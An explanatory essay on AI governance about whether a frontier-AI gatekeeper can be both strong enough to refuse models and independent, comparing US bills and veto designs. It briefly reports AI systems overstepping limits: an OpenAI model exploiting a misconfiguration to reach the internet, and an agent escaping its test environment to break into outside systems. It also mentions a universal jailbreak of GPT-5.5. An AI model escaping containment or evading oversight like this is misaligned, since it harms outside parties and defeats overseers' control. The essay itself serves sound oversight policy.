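# Independent gatekeepers for frontier AI: can a body be strong enough to refuse and independent of both governments and developers?

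## What a gatekeeper for advanced AI would decide, and why independence is hard

A gatekeeper for frontier AI is a body that can stop a company from training, using or releasing one of the most capable AI models, either by withholding approval or by objecting. Governments have long had such bodies for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. No US statute creates one for frontier AI, and during 2026 politicians, company heads and legal scholars began to argue in earnest over whether to create one.

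People who want a gatekeeper usually want it to have refusal power, which is the ability to stop a developer that wants to go ahead, in practice as well as on paper. They also want it to be independent of both the companies it regulates and the government that set it up. A body is formally independent if law or its own statutes protect it through rules on appointment, dismissal, budget and instructions. Its actual independence is how far it makes decisions without giving in to pressure. A body can have either kind without the other. A regulator with excellent statutes may still be captured, meaning that it drifts toward the interests of the firms it oversees and away from the public's, and governments sometimes go years without interfering with a body that has no legal protection.

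### Frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from a broad mass of data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The dangers the paper lists include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

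The definition covers models that "could" have such abilities because nobody can reliably predict which ones will. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore have regulators start with any model that advances the state of the art, and use the amount of computation in a training run as a first way of spotting one. They exclude narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program that proposes toxic molecules, and concede that the definition is too imprecise for a statute. In looser everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

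Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier AI models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent misuse. A thief, or the developer itself, can also put a copy of the model where nobody can recall it. This third problem is the main reason to want a gatekeeper, because a later fine cannot recover the copy.

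### Where someone could stop a model

The earliest point of control is the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, which a handful of companies design and make, and the United States already restricts their export to China. A gatekeeper at this point would not need the developer's cooperation, but it would know very little about the model, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and the model does not exist when they are sold.

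The next stage is training, where a rule might require a developer to assess the risks and show that it can protect a model from theft before it starts a large run. Anderljung and colleagues point to precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Recent events have made the case for early control less speculative. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

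The developer then usually uses a finished model internally before releasing it to the public. Staff use it for research, which can include building its successor. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, thinks it is practical in principle to require developers to evaluate a model before this internal use. Lorica questions who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model has met them, and a developer's own assessment may not be enough.

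Most people have release in mind as the checkpoint, which is visible and resembles the approval of a new drug. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues against making it the main one. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Toner argues that companies badly want to launch fast, so any check required before a launch will come under pressure to finish quickly. Toner would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company, whether or not a launch is near. These would also catch misuse by insiders and leaks to adversaries, which a release check misses.

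Some control remains after release if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off or be ordered to do so. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can run copies that it cannot switch off.

### Tests, audits, licences and vetoes

Proposals for AI oversight often mention testing, auditing, licensing and blocking in one breath, though the powers involved are very different.

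Testers set a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and record how far it gets, or they try to defeat its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the model's safeguards in general, and published the result, as the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). The institute has no legal power to hold a model back, so it was up to OpenAI to decide how to respond.

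An audit examines a company's conduct. The auditor goes through records and procedures and reports whether the company did what a written standard requires. Gadinis thinks AI lacks such a standard, and that without one inspectors have nothing to inspect against.

A licence is permission that a developer must have before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues contrast it with ordinary supervision, in which an authority fines a company, names it publicly or bars it from the market after it breaks a rule. When a developer needs a licence for release, the arrangement is pre-release approval.

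A veto is a power to stop something that would otherwise go ahead. It resembles a licence, but the two differ most when the gatekeeper does nothing: a model that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject to a veto can be released. An understaffed licensing office therefore delays every developer, but an understaffed veto holder lets every model through. A government could make a veto ineffective by cutting the holder's budget, without changing the law.

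Only the licence and the veto can stop a model. A test or an audit has force only if someone else acts on it, by refusing a licence, suing, declining to insure or not buying. The Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this distinction in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It asks for tests before release, government-approved assessors to check that developers meet the standards, and, separately, a clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment.

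### Who decides in December 2026

In the United States, developers decide whether to launch their own models. Every major developer publishes a safety framework listing the capabilities that would stop a launch, and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. Gadinis notes that since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish these frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. But on ARI's reading, no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

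Developers do sometimes restrain themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners in cyber defence. But according to ARI, over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and no outside standard prevented this.

The federal government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit housed within the standards institute NIST. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them. Google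 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The agreements give CAISI access to models but no power to refuse them. Its position has weakened since the spring. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government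 has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI.

Now that publication has ended, outsiders have little evidence to work with. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That is an overstatement, because CAISI and the British institute are also testing models, but it is nearly true for a member of the public who wants to check a claim about an American model.

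A second federal channel runs through the security agencies. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

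In the White House accord of 29 September, companies agreed to work with independent auditors. President Trump also signed it and said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but named no members (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The six companies that signed have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

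None of these arrangements lets an official refuse a model, but the government has still stopped some. In June 2026 it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. The country therefore has some power to refuse models, but no gatekeeper responsible for using it.

### From licensing to a dedicated regulator

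The idea of requiring advance approval for AI systems is older than the current models. In a January 2022 poll, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, 52 percent of US respondents supported a regulator, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that would approve certain AI systems in advance. By spring 2023 the proposal had prominent backers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency at a Senate hearing that May, and Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, called for "a licensing regime".

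*Frontier AI Regulation*, published that summer, turned the idea into a design. Its 24 listed contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. They proposed standards for safe development first, then registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and then ways to secure compliance. The compliance options were increasingly strict: voluntary certification, which they expected to be insufficient alone; a supervisory authority with powers to investigate and punish; and a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one.

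They were wary of licensing, the strictest option. They wrote that it was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. They also anticipated regulatory capture, because a regulator without enough expertise depends on the industry for information. Their suggested remedies included rotating staff and imposing a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies. They offered no opinion on which agency, new or existing, should hold the power, though they called the question very important.

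Congress did not take up the design. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an independent oversight body in September 2023, without result, and for the next two years the federal government relied on voluntary testing. In May 2026 Axios reported that the administration was weighing preclearance of new models, which the June order expressly did not authorise. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that by July officials were considering something closer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Three specialists writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* thought that industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

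The most direct call for a public agency came in September, when Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) proposed a commission, ideally with five members, that could investigate, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein left open whether it should license models. By then, industry leaders were asking for rules themselves, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Several bills have since reached Congress, but none is law.

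The 2023 design guarded mainly against ignorance and capture by industry. By 2026, Sunstein and Gadinis worry at least as much about the White House. Sunstein sees a good argument for keeping the commission independent to reduce political pressure, but doubts that Congress still has the constitutional authority to do so. Gadinis finds that each of the 2026 proposals ultimately depends on a federal official whom the president can fire at will.

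### The argument that no gatekeeper can be both

A more general argument, which would apply in any country, lies behind these worries. The version below is a reconstruction, since Gadinis, Sunstein and others each make only parts of it, for their own purposes.

1. A gatekeeper must be able to stop a developer that does not want to stop.
2. That power comes from a state, from control of an input that the developer needs, or from the developer's own consent.
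3. Whoever supplies the power can withdraw it or redirect it.
4. A body whose power another party can withdraw is not independent of that party.
5. So no gatekeeper is both strong and independent of every supplier of its power.

The conclusion excludes only a gatekeeper that is wholly independent of both governments and developers. It still allows a state agency to be wholly independent of developers, or a body set up by a developer to be wholly independent of the state. The middle route in premise 2 doesn't easily avoid the conclusion, because a chip supplier acting as gatekeeper would be selling to the companies it judged and would itself be subject to some state's law.

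Premise 1 is close to a definition, but one can dispute it. Developers might accept an outside verdict voluntarily because customers and insurers trusted it, and that might be enough for most models in most years. But refusal matters most when a developer has a great deal to gain from going ahead, and the abandoned commitments that ARI describes are a reason to doubt that it would consent then.

Premise 2 has a gap. Money, insurance and skilled staff are inputs too, so a gatekeeper might get its power from several suppliers at once. If any one supplier's input were enough to stop a developer, the gatekeeper could still refuse after losing all the others. It would then depend on the suppliers as a group but not on any single one, and premises 3 and 4 do not obviously cover that case.

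Premise 3 assumes that one party can withdraw a gatekeeper's power in a single act and without consequences. But a legislature may create an agency while the president appoints its head. Removal protection, a rule that the head can be removed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty, is meant to keep those two powers separate. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, it has been mostly unavailable in the United States, though not elsewhere. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to respect such a rule anyway, and thinks the promise could matter even though no court would enforce it. Timing also matters, because a gatekeeper can refuse a model in days, while repealing a statute usually takes months or years. A government that can withdraw the power only by legislation will therefore often be too late to change the outcome for that model.

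Premise 4 looks the weakest. It infers that a body isn't independent from what a supplier could do, and by that reasoning hardly any institution would be independent. Legislatures can cut courts' budgets and narrow their jurisdiction, yet judges still rule against governments. The precedent Gadinis favours also counts against the premise. A group of securities regulators can veto appointments to the board that writes international accounting standards but has no other power over it, so the group can shape the board without dictating a standard.

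Premise 4 has a serious defence. A threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Officials who know they may lose their jobs or their budget if they refuse will adjust their decisions in advance, and no outsider will see it happen. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers hold a similar view of personal freedom: someone who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the other never interferes. Readers who find this persuasive will accept the premise as it stands. Those who care only about actual independence will want evidence of how often bodies with revocable power have refused something important to those who gave them that power.

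### If the gatekeeper answered to nobody

If someone did build a gatekeeper that no government, company or supplier could influence, it could decide which companies may sell the most valuable technology of the period and which capabilities the public may have. It could approve unsafe systems, refuse safe ones, or favour one developer over another, and nobody could correct it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that even competent regulation can entrench the leading companies.

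The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) already makes a smaller version of this complaint. It objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and determines which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. That scheme is voluntary, and the director answers to the president. The objection would be much stronger against a gatekeeper with a binding veto and no superior.

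Most designs therefore keep some outside control over the gatekeeper. ARI wants final authority to stay with government whatever private assessors do, and in the same document wants the penalties for breaking the rules kept clear of "political whims". Sunstein would have courts review the commission's rules and penalties. Premise 4 does not distinguish between these controls, but they work quite differently. A court that strikes down a refusal has to give reasons and usually sends the matter back to the same officials, whereas a president who dismisses those officials can choose who decides the next case.

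## The power to refuse: what makes a veto real

To refuse a model in practice, a gatekeeper needs legal authority over the developer, access to the model, staff who can judge what they find, and time to finish. It also needs a rule that the developer must wait if the review is unfinished. A statute can grant the authority, but the other conditions depend on budgets and procedure, and without them the gatekeeper has a legal veto it can seldom use.

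### Authority, access and staff

In the summer of 2026 the US government delayed a model without clear authority to do so. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Altman announced this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, sees the episode as formalising a practice of government approval.

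The delay worked because OpenAI went along with it. A company that resisted would have asked which law required it to wait, and there was no public answer. In August the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration which legal authorities it planned to use for such restrictions, whether they included export controls on foreign nationals inside the United States, and which officials made the decisions. An informal request can be very effective against a company that fears retaliation, but much less so against one willing to sue.

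Without access, a gatekeeper has to judge a model by what its developer chooses to disclose. CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements, while most of the 2026 bills would make access compulsory. The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, goes furthest. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure to the department, including data centres. The department's head would decide what counts as advanced. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

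An order to stop is also useless if the developer cannot carry it out. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act to address this. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Act would do nothing about copies of published or stolen weights.

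Staffing is the part legislators most easily neglect, because a bill can assign duties without funding anyone to perform them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a leading House bill for this. CAISI, the obvious candidate to do the work, is already short of money and leadership.

### What happens when the gatekeeper runs out of time

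A gatekeeper with too few staff can lose its power to refuse in practice, even if it has a legal veto over every model. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and the gatekeeper can test only 17. If models are approved automatically when the gatekeeper doesn't object, the other 13 are released untested.

If silence means refusal, those 13 models wait, and the backlog grows by 13 a year. After two years it reaches 26 models, about a year and a half of work for the team. Every company in the queue would complain to Congress, which might provide more money or abolish the requirement. If silence means approval, the same shortage could last for years before anyone outside the agency noticed.

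Besides hiring, the team can use a quick preliminary screen to choose which models to test. Suppose one of the 30 models is dangerous. A team that picks its 17 at random will miss it 43 percent of the time. A screen that puts the dangerous model among the 17 nine times out of ten cuts that to 10 percent. To do as well by hiring alone, the team would have to test 27 models a year instead of 17. The screen has to be accurate, though, and developers will learn what it tests for.

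If a missed deadline counts as approval, developers also have an incentive to answer the regulator's questions slowly or submit several models at once. A statute can reduce this incentive by starting the review period only when the application is complete and pausing it while the developer owes an answer. The US Food and Drug Administration also has review deadlines, but a drug does not go on sale merely because the agency missed one.

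Under OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the blueprint's gate "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", so the agency would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch, because it thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier developers.

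The evaluator also could not block a model under the blueprint. Much of the pressure on developers would come from liability for severe harms, and companies that followed the procedures would not get general immunity. The institute calls liability the hardest part to specify, because the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. Even a good standard would make a company pay only after the harm had occurred.

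### The proposals compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. The third bill revises the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

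The table compares these with OpenAI's blueprint and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn. An independent verification organisation is a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer meets specified safety outcomes.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | If nobody has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The model waits |
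| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Tests come before deployment, but the Secretary has to act to block it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent verification organisations | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The model goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government | The model goes ahead |
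| OpenAI's blueprint | Private assessors and CAISI | Not the evaluator | The developer may release after the deadline |
| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The model goes ahead |

Only MONITOR, a licensing scheme, has a default that clearly favours the gatekeeper. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. With the staffing in the example above, it would produce the queue of 13 models.

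The SAFE draft is stronger in most other respects. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, whereas the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal standards. But most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues regard as its biggest problem. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but during those 18 months would not have the inspectors who could show that a model needed to be stopped.

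The July version of FRONTIER is the easiest to examine in detail because the Office of Rep. Trahan published a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would have to retain a verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would require a preliminary determination and last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

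This is a real power to refuse, but it lapses unless an official keeps acting. Provisional and final orders together last 135 days. If the Secretary does nothing after that, the developer may go ahead without having fixed the problem. The developer could also demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Under the bill, defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Whether that would deter a developer depends on how much a delay would cost. If a 90-day delay cost $2 billion, or about $22 million a day, the developer would save money by defying the order and paying $10 million a day for a single violation. Several violations could multiply the fine. But the bill also makes wilful violations a crime, and executives would probably worry more about prosecution than about the fine.

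Coverage is a further weakness. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a verifier only for companies that over the previous three years had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An emergency order could apply to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but no verifier would monitor the smaller developers. The bill also lets officials raise the computation threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability, so dangerous models could end up below the threshold.

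The July bill would have limited the government too, by making emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not have improvised with export controls again on those grounds, though it could still have used them by giving a different reason. The bill would also have barred states from adding their own obligations in the areas it covered. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

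### How much evidence a refusal needs

Once a gatekeeper has tested a model and found something worrying, it has to decide whether the danger justifies the delay. A simple rule is to refuse when the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of waiting:

p × H > C

For example, if the delay would cost $2 billion and the catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm, the gatekeeper should refuse whenever p, the probability of catastrophe, is above 2/500, or 0.4 percent. It should therefore refuse a model with a 99.5 percent chance of causing no catastrophe.

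The developer's threshold is different because it bears most of the cost of delay but only as much of the harm as a court could make it pay. If that is $10 billion, its threshold is 2/10, or 20 percent. For any risk between 0.4 and 20 percent, the company gains by going ahead while society as a whole loses, and this is where a gatekeeper is most useful. The SAFE draft would narrow this range by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would raise the $10 billion. But no liability rule can make a company pay more than it is worth, including its insurance.

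The rule assumes that waiting removes all of the danger. If the developer can remove only half of the risk during the delay, the threshold doubles to 0.8 percent. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, delaying one company removes very little risk and the threshold becomes very high. A gatekeeper that covers every developer can therefore justify refusals that would make little sense if it covered only some of them.

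Such small probabilities are hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a dangerous failure occurs in fewer than 0.4 percent of test runs, testers would need about 750 independent runs without a failure. Real catastrophes aren't repeatable, independent events, because they depend on who gets hold of the model and what they try to do with it. The gatekeeper's estimate will therefore be partly a judgement, and a company that stands to lose $2 billion has a strong reason to contest it.

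The July FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives uses something close to this rule as the benchmark for its verifiers. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But the Secretary cannot block a model for failing that test. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so a model expected to do more harm than good could stay on the market if the danger was not imminent.

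The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, considers this restraint a strength. Specialists would carry out the assessments, while the Commerce Department would set the criteria for licensing them and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

It is hard to tell from the text how far the word "imminent" restrains the Secretary. The text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

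Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the harm could come much later. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster next year would arguably qualify today. But a court might well decide that Congress meant something more urgent, and the Secretary would find out only after issuing an order.

The SAFE draft appears to distinguish stopping a model in an emergency from refusing its release. Jacobs describes the emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", while Hashim and colleagues describe a power to block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The second wording could cover a model whose risks were small and distant but still unacceptable.

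### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson, quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, be open about the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain a robust security programme. The quoted summary does not explain how the government would stop a model, which became the main subject of dispute.

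According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order. It would need to make a detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public.

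Under Anthropic's draft, "without deference" means that the judge would decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. When a company challenges an ordinary regulator, an American judge usually asks whether the agency reasoned properly from the evidence, and may uphold a technical finding that the judge would not have reached alone. The draft would also require the Secretary to win in court before stopping the model, and the developer could go ahead in the meantime unless the court granted temporary relief. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary stops the model first and then defends the order.

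Under Anthropic's draft, a hostile official would have to persuade a judge whom the president cannot dismiss, and there is a serious reason to want this protection. The government had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June. Under the FRONTIER procedure, a Secretary with a grudge could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. At $22 million a day, a 45-day order would cost the company about $1 billion, even if a judge later found it baseless. Hashim also reads the bill as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted, but thinks this explains the draft without excusing it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said more sharply that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone.

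Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model (C in the rule above) but not the harm of failing to block one (p × H). The objection is somewhat overstated, because the department's whole petition would be an argument about that danger. Still, only the developer's lawyers could point to a list of harms in the statute.

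Critics also object to the evidence that would reach the court. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or set standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so a judge would have no official standard for deciding whether a model was too dangerous.

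The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to get than it is today. If Calvin is right, the bill would leave the country with less power to refuse a model, even though it would create a federal veto.

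Hashim does consider the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems.

A veto that depends on a court need not be this weak. The discussion draft from which FRONTIER grew, floated in June, also relied on courts. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, that draft would let a state or federal attorney general go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release. The case would start from an outside expert's finding, measured against a level of acceptable risk that CAISI had set. Under Anthropic's draft,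 by contrast, the department must argue separately from the evaluators, and the judge may not defer to either.

A better compromise would have the judge give no deference to the Secretary but real weight to a licensed verifier's finding, and would stop the model for a few weeks while the court heard the case. A vindictive official could not easily fabricate such a finding. A developer might still lose a few weeks to a mistaken one, and the arrangement would depend on the quality of the verifiers.

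### Whether release is the right checkpoint

Most of these procedures call for a decision when a company wants to launch something, which puts the gatekeeper under pressure to hurry. Helen Toner's alternative, roughly quarterly assessments inside each company, would avoid that pressure.

These assessments would also ease the staff shortage. If there are about five frontier developers, quarterly assessments come to 20 a year, and a team that can do 17 would miss three instead of 13. This understates the shortfall, because assessing everything a company has running takes more work than testing one model. But the workload would be predictable, and developers could not overwhelm the gatekeeper by submitting several models in the same month.

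An incident in July 2026 supports Toner's view that much of the danger comes before release. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent used two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, to escape its test environment and break into several outside systems. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that one victim, the AI software platform Hugging Face, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. A release check would have come too late to prevent this. A quarterly visit might also have missed it, though inspectors could have asked how the company contained its tests. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for a pre-deployment testing framework.

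The bills differ in how early they apply. MONITOR requires approval before release, although its sponsor had written in September that independent monitors inside the companies were one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The July FRONTIER bill's emergency orders extend to development and internal use. SAFE is closest to Toner's idea because its evaluators would work inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit the inputs to development or how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A gatekeeper with that power could refuse a way of developing AI as well as a particular model.

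Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved in the same direction in November, a month after the leak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for evaluators inside the companies and for the government to have the power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would give evaluators time to work before the model's most consequential internal use.

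Regular assessment has its own weakness. By the time of a quarterly assessment, the model is already running and the company's research may depend on it, so stopping it is harder than refusing permission for a launch. An assessor who can only write reports will have little effect on a company determined to continue.

One way to restore the leverage is to make release conditional on a recent assessment. A company could launch without a further check if it had passed within the past three months and had not substantially changed the model since. Otherwise, it would have to wait. The gatekeeper would do most of its work away from launch dates but could still withhold permission to launch. Publishing a model's weights probably deserves a separate check even after a recent pass, because it is irreversible.

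## Independence from developers: capture, expertise and who pays

A gatekeeper with full legal power to refuse a model may never use that power, because its officials depend on the developers or have come to think like them. An outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell whether the officials gave in to the company or found its evidence convincing.

### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly pushes regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the wording of a law or in the way officials apply it. Accusations of capture usually start from a decision that pleased an industry, which is not enough to meet this definition.

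Anyone alleging capture must therefore describe the public interest precisely enough that the description could be proved wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry pursued that shift deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Carpenter and Moss compare weaker evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which is a reason to question the son but not enough to convict him.

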